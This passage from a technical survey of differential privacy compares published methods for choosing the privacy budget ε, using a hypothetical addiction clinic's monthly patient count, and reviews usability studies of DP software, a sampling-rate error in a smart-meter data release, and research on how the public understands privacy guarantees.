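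The VaultGemma Team began with ordinary batches and then switched to random sampling. Random batches vary in size, which slows the chips down, so the program pads small batches with empty entries and cuts large ones to a fixed size. The privacy accounting allows for both changes, and the padding made up less than 2% of a batch. Google has since released its tools for drawing batches and calculating ε in one library, which should make mismatches between the two steps less common. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes the library. Gboard avoids the problem because DP-FTRL's guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling.

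### Tuning runs that nobody counted

Developers usually train a model several times to find good settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and publish the best result. If the trial runs use private data, the choice of settings depends on that data. Xu and colleagues say that Gboard's guarantees don't cover this tuning or the use of live tests to help choose the final version. To fit its scaling laws, the VaultGemma Team trained seven models with different learning rates for each combination of size and noise. The team doesn't mention these runs when it explains how it calculated ε.

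In practice, the leak is probably small. Choosing one of seven learning rates reveals less than three bits of information, and one phone among millions will hardly ever change which rate is chosen. Xu and colleagues add that the best learning rate and cap were much the same for all languages, so tuning seemed unnecessary. They also did part of the tuning on public data, which uses none of the privacy budget. But differential privacy is supposed to hold in the worst case, and an argument about what is likely doesn't provide that guarantee.

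A developer can account for the privacy loss from tuning by using private selection, the method used for Israel's birth data. The total is then twice the privacy loss of a single run, so Gboard's best ε would rise from 0.994 to about 2 and the model would drop from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

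## Proposed methods for setting the privacy budget

The limit of 10 on ε in Google's tiers and in the plans for Israel's birth registry was based on values that had proved workable in earlier projects. Researchers have also proposed ways to derive ε from something a decision-maker can judge directly, such as an acceptable error, a sum of money or a level of suspicion. To compare these methods, suppose the addiction clinic wants to publish only the number of patients it treated in October, which was 240, using Laplace noise with the patient as the unit of privacy. An employer wants to know whether a certain employee is one of the 240.

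### Starting from accuracy

The simplest method leaves the employer out. The clinic decides how large an error *a* it can tolerate and how small the probability *p* of a larger error has to be. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε exceeds *a* with probability e^(−εa), so the clinic needs

ε ≥ ln(1/p) / a.

If the health authority wants the figure to be within 10 patients of the truth 95% of the time, ε must be at least ln(20)/10, or about 0.30.

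The authority may not be able to justify a limit of 10 rather than 15. De Fondeville suggests starting from the conclusion that readers want to draw, and treating the noise as one more source of uncertainty beside those the data already has. Suppose the authority will fund a second doctor if a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate shows that demand exceeds 200 patients a month. If demand is really 240, the number of patients still varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15, so the test misses the excess 14% of the time even with exact figures. Health researchers commonly accept a miss rate of 20%. The clinic's test stays within that rate if ε is at least 0.21, and at 0.21 the noise has a 95% range of ±14. This rule allows more noise than the first because noise with a standard deviation of 7 adds little to a natural variation of 15.

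With a larger dataset, analysts can set a smaller privacy budget for the same loss of reliability. In de Fondeville's example, they test whether an average is above zero and may lose at most 1% of the test's reliability. With Gaussian noise, this requires a μ (the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy) of 7.9 for 15 people, 0.28 for 100 and 0.048 for 500. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best attack for detecting who is in the dataset would find practically everyone in the smallest one, 9% of people in the middle one and 5.5% in the largest, barely more than the 5% that guessing would find.

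Starting from accuracy tells a clinic which ε it needs, but not whether its patients should accept it. This approach also gives the weakest protection to small groups, whose members are easiest to recognise. To publish a village's 20 patients to within one, the clinic needs ε = 3, at which a suspicion of 10% can rise to 69%. The clinic must also not base its tolerance on the confidential count. If it allowed an error of 5% of the true figure and announced the resulting ε of 0.2496, anyone could calculate that the true figure is 240. De Fondeville therefore advises analysts to plan as if the data did not exist yet, using only public information.

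### Limiting the chance of identification

Lee and Clifton's *How Much Is Enough?* (2011) starts from the attacker. It assumes a public list of n people, all but one of whom are in the data. The attacker knows everything about them except who is missing. The practitioner supplies n and the highest acceptable probability, c, that the attacker identifies the missing person. Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, restate the formula as

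ε = (ΔT/Δv) · ln((n − 1)c / (1 − c)).

Here ΔT is the most the statistic can change when one person is removed, and Δv is the most it can differ between two datasets the attacker considers possible. For a count of people with some property, both are normally 1.

Suppose the clinic has 241 patients and one of them did not come in October. The total is 240 whoever was absent, so this method is needed only if the clinic counts a subgroup, such as patients under 30. With a limit of 25%, ε = ln(240 × 0.25/0.75) = ln 80 ≈ 4.38. At that value, rounding the noisy count to the nearest whole number gives the exact count 89% of the time.

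ε comes out so large because the attacker starts with a suspicion of 1 in 241 about each person. An employer who already has a suspicion of 10% about someone could become 90% certain. The method also needs the values of everyone on the list to be public, and its answer depends on them. In Lee and Clifton's examples with four people and a limit of one third, ε ranges from 0.34 to 1.62.

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, raise two objections. The first is that learning who took part in a study may be harmless, although at an addiction clinic participation is itself the sensitive information. The second is that the attacker's belief will usually change in much the same way whether or not a given person takes part, so the person has little reason to worry about it. This is true at small ε, but at ε = 4.38 taking part can make a result up to 80 times as likely.

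### Putting a price on the harm

Hsu and colleagues propose a model with two parties, a researcher and the people whose data the researcher wants. Each person faces an expected cost E even without taking part, because an insurer or employer may find out the secret in some other way. Taking part can raise the probability of any harmful outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so it adds at most (e^ε − 1)E to the expected cost. If the researcher pays this amount to each of N participants out of a budget B, then

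(e^ε − 1) · E · N ≤ B.

The study must also be accurate enough. To estimate the share of people with some property to within T, except with probability α, Hsu and colleagues require

2e^(−NT²/12) + e^(−TNε/2) ≤ α.

The first term covers the error from surveying only a sample and the second covers the noise.

Hsu and colleagues' medical example is a study of smokers who fear that their health insurer will find out and raise their premiums. The researcher has $30,000 and wants an estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 20,000 participants and ε = 0.0083 would meet the accuracy condition, and the $30,000 would cover them if E were at most $182. But smokers pay $1,274 more for insurance, and they assume a 20% chance that the insurer finds out anyway. This makes E about $255. No combination of N and ε then satisfies both the accuracy and budget conditions, so they conclude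 that the study is not feasible.

This conclusion is fragile, because the same formulas would make the study feasible if the chance of discovery were 19%. The accuracy condition also greatly overstates the error, as Hsu and colleagues partly concede when they say that better study designs need far fewer people. By an exact calculation for 1,000 smokers at ε = 0.083, the estimate would be within five points of the truth 96% of the time, and the payments would total about $22,000.

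The model also implies that a private study can be cheaper than an ordinary one. For a survey of film ratings, Hsu and colleagues calculate a cost of $575 for an ordinary study with 115 people and about $40 for a private one with 20,000, because each participant in the private study risks so little. These figures leave out payment for people's time. At a dollar each, the private study would cost more than $20,000.

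The clinic already has its data and doesn't need to recruit anyone, so Hsu and colleagues would limit the added cost per person instead. Suppose a patient would lose $30,000 in wages if the employer found out, and there is a 1% chance of that happening anyway, so the expected cost E is $300. If the clinic is willing to add at most $30 to that, ε can be at most ln(1 + 30/300), or 0.095. At that ε, the noise has a 95% range of ±31. The ±10 accuracy the health authority wants could increase the expected cost by up to $105 per patient.

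However, nobody knows E, and the result depends directly on it. If the chance of discovery is 2% instead of 1%, the permitted ε falls by half. The formula also fails when ε is large. At ε = 10 it gives an added cost of $6.6 million per patient, 220 times the wages the patient could lose. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost should level off at some maximum.

### Limiting how far a suspicion may rise

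Kazan and Reiter ask decision-makers for a risk profile, which states the highest acceptable suspicion after publication for every possible suspicion beforehand. If the secret is whether someone is in the data, Bayes' rule gives the largest ε that keeps an attacker who starts at p from going above q:

ε = ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ).

The agency calculates this for every p and uses the smallest result. In an example close to the clinic's, a healthcare provider wants to publish a count of cancer patients. It accepts a suspicion of up to 25% after publication, or three times the original suspicion if that is higher.

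| Suspicion before | Highest acceptable suspicion after | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (1 in 241) | 25% | 4.38 |
| 1% | 25% | 3.50 |
| 8.3% | 25% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.79 |
| 30% | 90% | 3.04 |
| over 33% | no limit | any |

The provider must therefore use ε = 1.30. Kazan and Reiter calculate that with whole-number noise at this value, the published count is exact 57% of the time. A stricter agency that lets a suspicion rise by only half would get an ε of 0.51, and one that lets it rise sixfold would get 2.04. The first row of the table has the same ε as Lee and Clifton's method, which considers only that row's attacker. This profile sets no limit for an employer who is already 50% sure, but an ε of 1.30 keeps that employer from going above 79%.

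The calculation uses no confidential data, so the agency can publish its reasoning along with ε. It assumes that an attacker can't learn anything about one person from another person's record. Data from a clinic that treats couples violates this assumption, because an attacker who learns that one partner is a patient will suspect that the other is too. The formula also covers only one release, and Kazan and Reiter leave repeated releases to later work.

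Decision-makers may also find a whole profile no easier to choose than ε, and they may loosen it until the data is accurate enough. Kazan and Reiter illustrate this with infant deaths among the 4,012 births in Durham County, North Carolina, in 2020. Their hypothetical agency wants less than about a 10% chance that noise will change whether the county appears to meet a national target of 6 deaths per 1,000 births. If the true rate is only 0.25 away from the target, the agency has to use the loosest profile it considered, at ε = 2.20, which lets a suspicion rise from 10% to 50%. The real rate was 6.2, about one death over the target. The agency might do better to publish a less accurate count and warn readers that it cannot show whether the county met the target.

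### Looking at the people in the data

A data holder may care more about the people in its own dataset than about every possible dataset. Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, propose an indicator of each person's disclosure risk. For a count, the indicator is the amount by which the true result would change if that person's record were removed, plus 1/ε. The data holder decides how similar people's indicators should be, and a program finds the largest ε that meets this requirement.

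In one example, one of three patients has a disease and the data holder wants to publish the number of cases. At ε = 1, the patients' indicators are 1, 1 and 2, so the sick patient stands out. At ε = 0.1, they are 10, 10 and 11. If the data holder wants the lowest indicator to be at least 90% of the highest, ε = 0.1 is small enough but ε = 1 is too large.

For the clinic's patient list, the method sets no limit. Removing any patient lowers the count by one, so all 240 indicators are equal at every ε, and the program would pick the largest value it was allowed to try. If the clinic instead computed the same count of the same patients from a register of all the town's residents, with a yes-or-no column for October, patients would stand out from other residents, and the 90% rule would limit ε to 0.11.

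An ε that depends on the data can also reveal something about the data. Suppose the program may choose from 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If nobody in the register is a patient, everyone's indicator is the same and the program picks 10. If one resident is a patient, it picks 0.1. Announcing ε would therefore reveal whether there is a patient. Keeping ε secret is not enough to prevent this, contrary to what Zhu and Castro Fernandez conclude, because the size of the noise also reveals it. The published figure is more than 5 away from zero 61% of the time with one patient and practically never with none, so a published figure of 17 would show that the register contains a patient.

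Zhu and Castro Fernandez also offer a version that adds noise to the choice of ε so that the holder can publish it. The total privacy loss is ε plus an extra budget, which doesn't grow with the number of values tried. To keep this noise small, the program compares the variance of people's indicators (scaled to at most 1) with a limit. In a register of 12,000 residents with one patient, this variance can't exceed 1/12,000, while with an extra budget of 1 the scale of the noise is about three times that. The program would probably fail to detect the one person who needs the protection. Zhu and Castro Fernandez acknowledge that the holder would have to set the limit almost at zero in such a case. The output of a program that satisfies differential privacy can't depend strongly on any one person's data, so the program can't adjust ε to protect that person.

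### Limiting an attack's success

The rule that an attacker can correctly identify at most e^ε times as large a share of members as the share of non-members it wrongly flags also works in reverse. If the clinic wants attackers with a false-alarm rate α to find at most a share w of its patients, it can set

ε = ln(w/α).

Limiting an attack to detecting 10% of patients at a 5% false-alarm rate gives ε = ln 2, or 0.69, and a 95% noise range of ±4.3. The same 10% limit at a 1% false-alarm rate gives ε = 2.30. The two limits sound alike, and a hospital board could easily approve either one. De Fondeville advises choosing the order of magnitude first and then refining it with realistic attacks. For people without training in statistics, he prefers to state the limit as the largest factor by which a suspicion can grow, since this avoids explaining two kinds of error.

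Setting the noise directly from the attack can also improve accuracy. For Gaussian noise, the limit of 10% at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a standard deviation of 2.75. If the clinic first translated the limit into ε = 0.69 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and then looked up the noise, it would use 5.2, because an (ε, δ) guarantee also has to hold for attackers who accept far fewer false alarms. Using 2.75 gives up some of that protection. An attacker who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 could then be four times as likely to flag a patient as to flag a non-patient, instead of twice as likely.

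De Fondeville calls this "failing gracefully", because such an attacker can come close to certainty in rare cases but can never reach it. He advises against publishing anything from a mechanism that can release some values exactly. For example, a method for private medians that picks its answer from the values in the data could return somebody's exact income, which would reveal that this person's record is in the data.

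An auditor can also attack the real software and measure how often the attack succeeds. For the clinic's count, the simplest attack, which flags the employee when the published figure is high, already reaches the limit of 10%. An audit could find a programming error, but it would not justify a larger ε.

Audits are more informative for complicated computations such as training a model, where known attacks often achieve much less than the formal limit allows. Hsu and colleagues hoped that such attacks would eventually guide the choice of ε, much as cryptographers choose parameters to withstand known attacks. But the comparison is imperfect, because a clinic can't take back a published figure when somebody invents a better attack. Cyffers makes a similar point about any privacy measure that considers only known attacks.

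### Seven answers for one clinic

| What the clinic decides | ε | 95% range of the noise | A suspicion of 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's expected loss may grow by $30 | at most 0.095 | ±31 | 11% |
| Residents in the town register must have similar indicators | at most 0.11 | ±27 | 11% |
| The test for a second doctor must work 80% of the time | at least 0.21 | ±14 | 12% |
| The count must be within 10 in 95% of cases | at least 0.30 | ±10 | 13% |
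| An attacker with 5% false alarms may find 10% of patients | at most 0.69 | ±4.3 | 18% |
| A suspicion may reach 25% or triple | at most 1.30 | ±2.3 | 29% |
| An attacker with a list of 241 people may be 25% sure who is missing | at most 4.38 | ±0.7 | 90% |

The largest ε in the table is 46 times the smallest, but the two methods that start from accuracy give the smallest ε that makes the figure useful, while the others give the largest ε that keeps the risk acceptable. At ε = 0.30, the clinic would meet both accuracy requirements and the three loosest privacy limits, so it would have no reason to go up to 1.30 just because one limit allows it. Only the limits in the first two rows conflict with the health authority's needs. To resolve that conflict, the clinic would have to decide whether it could justify adding $105 to each patient's expected loss, or whether the authority could manage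 with a rougher figure.

Publishing every month makes the conflict worse. For a patient who comes every month, twelve counts at ε = 0.30 add up to 3.6, well over the limit of 1.30. If the clinic divided 1.30 among the 12 months, each count would have a noise range of ±28. In this case, the choice between a monthly and a yearly limit therefore matters more than the choice between the attack limit and the suspicion limit.

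### Is the difficulty a flaw of differential privacy?

Cyffers argues that any rigorous method of measuring privacy risk would be as difficult to apply as ε, because people are bad at judging probabilities and how much a disclosure matters depends on who receives the information and under what conditions. She compares ε to the accuracy of a classifier. Most people can't say how accurate a classifier needs to be for a given task, so specialists work it out, and nobody has proposed abandoning accuracy as a measure. She worries that the phrase "no one knows how to set ε" gives organisations an excuse to use methods that seem easier but protect nobody, and that researchers then have to spend their time proving each of these methods unsafe.

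The clinic's case largely supports her. Every method in the table needs somebody to judge how much harm is acceptable or what an attacker already knows, and dropping differential privacy would not change that. If the clinic rounded its count to the nearest ten, it would still have to justify choosing ten rather than fifty. It could also no longer calculate the risk, because rounding by a fixed rule can reveal information about a person with certainty, as it can in census blocks.

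Other researchers, however, see the choice as an obstacle. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no rigorous method existed and that ε is hard to think about because it combines the opposing interests of researchers and participants in one number. Zhu and Castro Fernandez describe the choice as extremely hard for data holders without expert help. De Fondeville, writing in 2026, still blames the limited use of differential privacy largely on the failure to explain its parameters to non-specialists, though he agrees with Cyffers that deciding what risk is acceptable is a social and political matter. The two sides disagree more about whether existing guidance is good enough than about the mathematics. Cyffers considers it sufficient, but the clinic could follow published methods and still arrive at either 0.095 or 4.38.

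Part of the difficulty comes from differential privacy itself, because the same ε can mean very different risks. In Cyffers's emoji example, an ε of about 9.3 can be mild because there are 3,790 possible answers. At that ε, the scheme reports the true emoji about 75% of the time. With only two emoji, an ε of 1.1 would give the same 75% chance. With 3,790, a scheme at ε = 1.1 would report a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time and be nearly useless.

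The calculation is the same as Lee and Clifton's with 3,790 candidates and a limit of 75%, and it is just as weak against an attacker who already has a suspicion. An attacker's 75% certainty hardly matters for emoji, but it would matter a great deal if the 3,790 possibilities were medical diagnoses. Cyffers advises judging ε by its order of magnitude. This works for comparing two releases about the same kind of secret, but not for comparing a yes-or-no secret with one that has thousands of possibilities, because the same certainty then corresponds to values of ε that differ by a factor of more than eight.

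Her warning against chasing a small ε is better supported. When n people's devices each add Gaussian noise to a message, the ε for their combined total is roughly the ε of one message divided by √n. With 10,000 people, a developer can report a value 100 times smaller without adding more noise, by assuming that attackers see only the total. Developers can also report a small ε by protecting only one column of the data. A model that predicts a disease from patients' other health data may come with a strict guarantee for the diagnosis but none for the other data, even though the diagnosis can be inferred from them.

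Cyffers sees two possible explanations when every available algorithm needs a large ε. Researchers may not have found a good enough algorithm yet, or the task may be to learn exactly what the guarantee is meant to hide, as when an advertiser wants to predict which advertisement a particular person will click. The clinic faces the second situation in a village with one patient, where publishing the exact count would reveal the patient's secret whatever the value of ε.

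## Experiments with people who are not specialists

After a clinic has chosen a value of ε, somebody still needs to enter the right settings into a program, and somebody needs to explain the guarantee to patients and health officials. These people are seldom specialists. In *SoK*, a review of usability studies, Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) say that difficulties with implementation and communication often hold back adoption. Researchers have studied both by giving people software to use or explanations to read.

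### Analysts who may not look at the data

In *Lessons Learned*, Munilla Garrido, Liu and Matthes (2022) interviewed 24 privacy practitioners at nine major companies. They found that analysts wait through lengthy procedures for access to sensitive data, and that little except poorly enforced policies then prevents misuse. Differential privacy could let ordinary analysts explore the data through noisy answers, without direct access to it.

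DP Creator, a prototype from the open-source project OpenDP, lets people produce differentially private statistics through menus instead of code. It grew out of an earlier tool called PSI, which Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues tested with non-specialists in *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018) and then changed where it confused them. In *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023), Sarathy, Song and colleagues, some of whom had helped design DP Creator, watched 19 people use it. Nine were social scientists and ten managed research data archives, and none had training in differential privacy. Thirteen of them had to produce figures such as the average age from a public file of data on 30,000 Californians.

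Nine participants played depositors, who hold a dataset and publish statistics about it. They had to set ε and δ or accept the prototype's suggestion, which was ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for data that could cause material harm. The other ten played analysts, who could only query the data and had a fixed budget. Everyone, even depositors working with their own records, had to enter a lower and an upper limit for each numerical variable without looking at the data, because limits copied from the data can reveal somebody's record.

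Participants understood the budget fairly well. They could see that a larger share made a statistic more accurate, and they asked whether an extra statistic was worth leaving less budget for the others. The range limits confused them more. One analyst considered income more sensitive than age and entered a wider range to hide it better. With 30,000 records and ε = 0.1, the noise added to average income has a standard deviation of about $240 if the range is $0 to $500,000, and about $2,400 if it is $0 to $5 million. The guarantee is ε = 0.1 either way, so the wider range only makes the average less accurate.

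Another analyst had worked with similar data for a month but could not say whether one variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and ended up with an unreadable histogram. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the analyst enters 0 to 100, a chart with ten bars puts everyone in the first bar. In ordinary work the analyst would notice and try again, but under differential privacy each attempt uses up privacy budget. *Centering Policy and Practice* (Cummings and Sarathy, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80% of data analysis consists of cleaning and preparing data, which normally involves looking at it. An analyst who runs ten quick checks at ε = 0.05 each uses half of a budget of 1, which doubles the noise in the final results.

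DP Creator displayed the expected error of each statistic, but this did not always help. One analyst learned that the bars of a histogram could be off by about 300 people but could not tell whether that was a lot, because the size of the dataset was itself confidential. The datasets in the study had between 5,000 and 50,000 records. With ten bars, an error of 300 would be 60% of an average bar in the smallest dataset and 6% in the largest. The analyst could have judged the error from a noisy count of all records at ε = 0.01, which is accurate to within 300.

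Most participants who hesitated to use the tool trusted its algorithms but not their own choices. Depositors worried that they would be liable if a wrong entry exposed someone, and one said, "I don't feel like I could own the process."

### Programs that run and still break the guarantee

Analysts who can program have more freedom than DP Creator allows, but they can also make more kinds of mistakes. Ngong, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, gave 24 people in the United States an hour with one of four free Python software libraries. Half were classed as experts because they answered questions about differential privacy correctly, and half as novices. After reading a handout and a tutorial, they analysed invented records of restaurant visits with a total ε of 1.2. Task 1 was to count the visits on each weekday,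 task 2 to add up the minutes visitors spent there, and task 3 to average those minutes.

| Library (six users each) | Finished tasks | Correctness of finished tasks | Obstacles overcome | Satisfaction (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPrivLib | all three, by everyone | tasks 2 and 3 wrong for everyone | 27 of 31 | 64 |
| Tumult Analytics | task 1 by everyone, the others by most | all correct | 38 of 43 | 58 |
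| PipelineDP | task 1 by everyone, the others by some | mostly correct | 38 of 54 | 55 |
| OpenDP | tasks 2 and 3 by nobody | all correct | 22 of 79 | 38 |

Tumult, the company behind Tumult Analytics, gives a more exact figure for its own product. Its paper *Evaluating the usability of differential privacy tools with data practitioners* reports that 83% of the product's users, or five out of six, completed all three tasks successfully.

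Everyone who used DiffPrivLib finished, but all of them broke the privacy guarantee in tasks 2 and 3. They computed each total with Pandas, a data analysis library, and passed it to DiffPrivLib with a sensitivity they chose themselves. DiffPrivLib scaled its noise to that sensitivity, but it received only the total, so it could not check whether the sensitivity was right. The obvious choice of 1 happened to be correct for a count of visits, but for total minutes the programmer has to set a maximum and shorten every longer visit to it.

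Suppose a programmer gives each task ε = 0.4, states a sensitivity of 60 minutes and does not cap longer visits. A guest who stayed for three hours changes the total by 180 minutes, so their privacy loss is up to 1.2 instead of 0.4. If the programmer keeps the sensitivity of 1 from the counting task, the loss is up to 72. The mistake isn't visible in the output, because too little noise makes a result look better. The noise usually stays within 7.5 minutes with a sensitivity of 1, and within about 1,350 minutes with the correct value of 180. DiffPrivLib's users were also the most satisfied.

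Knowing the theory did not prevent mistakes in choosing the sensitivity. Some experts felt uneasy about their choice, but none of the three who used DiffPrivLib found a correct solution. One of them saw in the records that few people visited more than once a day and concluded that a sensitivity of 1 was enough. That choice depends on the private data and does not account for the few frequent guests, who need the protection most.

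Noise can also hide ordinary programming errors. An expert using PipelineDP mixed up text and numbers in the group names, so every true count was zero. The expert noticed only that the result was "very noisy". Afterwards, 10 of the 12 experts and 7 of the 12 novices could state the total budget they had used. One expert called the protection at a budget of 1.2 somewhat strong, another wanted 0.5 or less, and a novice considered it very strong.

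A graphical tool removes some of these obstacles. In *Can Graphical Tools Help Analysts Implement Differential Privacy?*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues asked 18 people, two-thirds of them non-experts, to use DP Wizard, a newer OpenDP tool that turns menu choices into a Python program. Participants computed the average and median time visitors spent in a restaurant, then edited the program to lower ε from 1 to 0.5 and to calculate a sum. All 18 finished in 12 to 42 minutes, whereas nobody in the earlier study completed more than one task with OpenDP's library.

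All 18 participants considered ε, but only five correctly set the cap on how many records one person can contribute. If the cap is one visit but a guest comes on all seven days, and the program does not discard the extra visits, that guest's privacy loss can reach 7 at a stated ε of 1. Only two participants considered the total privacy loss from repeated releases, although the task of lowering ε raised this question. Publishing the results at both 1 and 0.5 would give a total loss of 1.5. Only four could tell whether their edited analysis was correct. Dibia and colleagues conclude that all participants completed the tasks correctly, but this is too generous when 13 of the 18 got the cap wrong.

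Reports from everyday use are less informative about such errors. In *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries*, Mahankali and Hallett sorted 2,021 problems posted between 2020 and 2025 on the GitHub pages of five libraries. Incorrect use of a library's functions accounted for 31.5%, requests for example code for 16.7% and questions about correct usage for 14.1%. More than two-thirds of the posts concerned PySyft, a general-purpose framework, so the percentages mostly describe its users. DiffPrivLib accounted for only 31 posts, which may partly reflect how many people use it, but programmers also can't report errors they don't notice.

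In *I inherently just trust that it works*, by Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024), 17 analysts used OpenDP or DiffPrivLib and drew diagrams of how they thought the software worked. The least experienced analysts changed their ideas most, but neither library reliably corrected their misunderstandings. Participants based their trust on clear documentation, ease of use and the institutions behind a library, as well as on its open code. None of these shows whether a user has entered the right sensitivity.

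### A specialist's mistake in a real release

The energy-data company Recurve helped OhmConnect, which runs a "virtual power plant" of many households, share data from smart electricity meters. Ted found an error in the technical paper on the release. The noise gave the households in the calculation a guarantee of ε = 6.8. Because the calculation used a random sample of 12.4% of the households, the paper multiplied the two numbers and reported an ε of 0.843.

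Random sampling does strengthen the guarantee, but by the formula that also applies to random batches in model training:

ε = ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) = ln(1 + 0.124 × 896.8) = ln 112.2 = 4.72.

At ε = 6.8, a household's data can make a result up to 898 times as likely. This factor applies only if the household is in the sample, which has a probability of 12.4%. Otherwise its data has no influence and the factor is 1. The average is 0.124 × 898 + 0.876 × 1, or about 112. Sampling therefore divides the factor by about eight, which subtracts about 2.1 from ε, but the paper divided ε itself by eight.

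| | ε | Largest factor on the odds | A suspicion of 50% can rise to | A suspicion of 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.843 | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |
| Corrected | 4.72 | 112 | 99.1% | 93% |
| Without the benefit of sampling | 6.8 | 898 | 99.9% | 99% |

Multiplying ε by the sampling rate is nearly right when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, multiplying gives 0.0124 and the formula gives 0.0130. Somebody who learned the rule from such an example could apply it at ε = 6.8 without noticing the error. To achieve an ε of 0.843 after sampling, the release would have needed an ε of about 2.46 before sampling, and therefore 2.8 times as much Laplace noise.

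Even 4.72 may be too low. The formula assumes that every household was equally likely to be sampled, but the paper mentions stratified sampling, in which the analyst draws separately from groups of similar households. If most households in a small group are drawn, their chance of being sampled is far above 12.4%. Ted thinks it is unclear whether the formula still applies, and if it doesn't, ε is 6.8.

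DP Creator's users face the same risk, because the tool asks them whether their data is a simple random sample and how large the whole population is. For a simple random sample of 30,000 people out of 30 million, a program could add only the noise needed for ε = 7.45 and still satisfy ε = 1, because the sampling itself protects privacy. If a depositor wrongly said that the data was a simple random sample, the true ε would be 7.45 and no warning would appear. Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge that the Californian file in their study was not a simple random sample, although their instructions to participants described it as one.

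### What economists and the public understand

People who only read the published figures don't have to set any parameters, but they must decide whether the figures are good enough. In a survey by Williams and co-authors, which Dibia and colleagues summarise in *We Need a Standard*, economists were largely unaware of differential privacy, were not convinced it was needed, and did not know how to judge whether noisy data would serve their purpose. Many users of the 2020 census had reacted similarly.

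People asked for their data must decide whether the protection is good enough for them to share it. In 2021 Cummings and co-authors tested how common descriptions of differential privacy affect this decision. According to Ngong and colleagues, the descriptions raised people's expectations of privacy but not their willingness to share data. Sarathy and colleagues add that people worry about different kinds of leak, and that the wording of a description affects which leaks they expect differential privacy to prevent. For example, a patient may wrongly take "we add noise to protect your data" to mean that the clinic's files are safe from thieves.

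Other studies disagree about whether explanations encourage people to share. Xiong and co-authors found that people shared more when they read more about the implications, but few understood the explanations when tested, even among those who said they did. A German replication also found poor understanding. Smart and co-authors found hardly any effect on sharing, because people had made up their minds before they read about the protection. If consent depends little on understanding, an organisation cannot use people's agreement as evidence that they accept its ε.

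In 2023, Nanayakkara and co-authors tried to express ε itself in everyday terms, using odds. For the clinic's monthly count at ε = 1, with Laplace noise, such an explanation could read: "If you are a patient, the published number will make your employer suspect you in 50 cases out of 100. If you are not, it will do so in 18." At ε = 0.1 the second number would be 45, and at ε = 5 it would be less than one. A patient can compare these figures without knowing what an exponential is. But Franzen and co-authors found that, although numerical descriptions of risk improved understanding in general, people with low numeracy often struggled to follow them.

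Metaphors can explain differential privacy without numbers. Karegar and co-authors tested several, including a blurred photograph, and found that they improved understanding but also led to misinterpretations. The blurred photograph could mislead people because it suggests that the clinic publishes a fuzzy version of each patient's record, when the clinic publishes only a total. It also suggests that a face is either recognisable or not, whereas ε allows for degrees of suspicion.

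### What would help

The best evidence is about software design. Tumult Analytics requires programmers to set a total budget and a budget for each query, and it raises an error when they try something that would break the privacy guarantee. Otherwise it resembles Spark, which many of them know. OpenDP's library was just as strict but unfamiliar, and its error messages came from a programming language that the participants did not use. Strict software therefore need not be hard to use. With only six people per library, small differences between libraries mean little, but a result of five successes out of six for Tumult Analytics and none for DiffPrivLib would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

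The study's 2023 preprint, *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, notes that most of DiffPrivLib's users kept its default values, often without realising it. A depositor in the DP Creator study also expected to "go with the default values anyways". Whoever sets a default ε therefore effectively makes the decision for many people, which is an advantage if that person is careful. But defaults work only where one value suits most datasets, so there is none for values such as the longest restaurant visit or the highest income.

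For these settings, Sarathy and colleagues recommend that data holders describe every variable in detail, including its units and coding, and set aside part of the budget for a few basic noisy statistics that all analysts can use. Data holders can also take a limit from similar public data or use part of the budget to search for one, but Cummings and Sarathy point out that the search requires them to decide how much of the budget to use. Better descriptions would have helped the analyst who didn't know how a variable was coded, but a restaurant could not use them to find out how often its most frequent guest visits.

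Interfaces that display the error help when they also give people something to compare it with. ViP, a tool that shows how ε, accuracy and disclosure risk affect one another, helped practitioners without a background in differential privacy judge the noise. Sarathy and colleagues point out that such visualizations use up privacy budget if they depend on the real data. Short teaching materials are an improvement that is easier to provide. In Ngong and colleagues' study, both novices and experts rated a handout and tutorial as more useful for understanding than the libraries' own documentation, and novices answered more questions correctly afterwards.

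AI assistants can write much of the code. Dibia and colleagues cite *DPCheatSheet*, a 2025 paper by Chu and co-authors, for the finding that language models help but do not consistently produce correct results. Models have improved since, and they may now avoid a mistake like the one in the smart-meter paper. The data holder still has to supply facts such as how often one guest visits a restaurant or how a sample was drawn. Without them, even a program with no coding errors can rest on a wrong assumption.

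Review by a second specialist caught the smart-meter error, but only because the paper stated the original ε and the sampling rate as well as the result, 0.843. Certification, which NIST's guidelines call for, would have to cover each release as well as the software. Certifying DiffPrivLib's noise would not have stopped its six users from supplying the wrong sensitivity to a program that worked as intended. Participants in the DP Creator study wanted somebody to check their choices, but no experiment has yet tested whether certification reduces mistakes.

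Cummings and Sarathy argue that better tools will not resolve every difficulty, because people often want protection that differential privacy doesn't offer, for example against strangers who use census tables to guess a person's race from a surname. They also want ways to turn a list of feared harms into a unit of privacy, guidance on dividing a budget among several groups of analysts, and studies of how earlier steps such as sampling and filling in missing answers affect the guarantee. They describe governance as the least developed area. One unanswered question is what people can do when a deployment goes wrong, as it did for the households whose ε was 4.72 or more instead of 0.843.

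## Registries, labels and other ways of reporting a guarantee

The smart-meter paper gave enough numbers for a specialist to check its ε, but many organisations publish less. In 2019 Cynthia Dwork and two colleagues proposed a public registry of the choices organisations make when they apply differential privacy, so that outsiders could check them and other organisations could learn from them.

### How seven organisations chose ε

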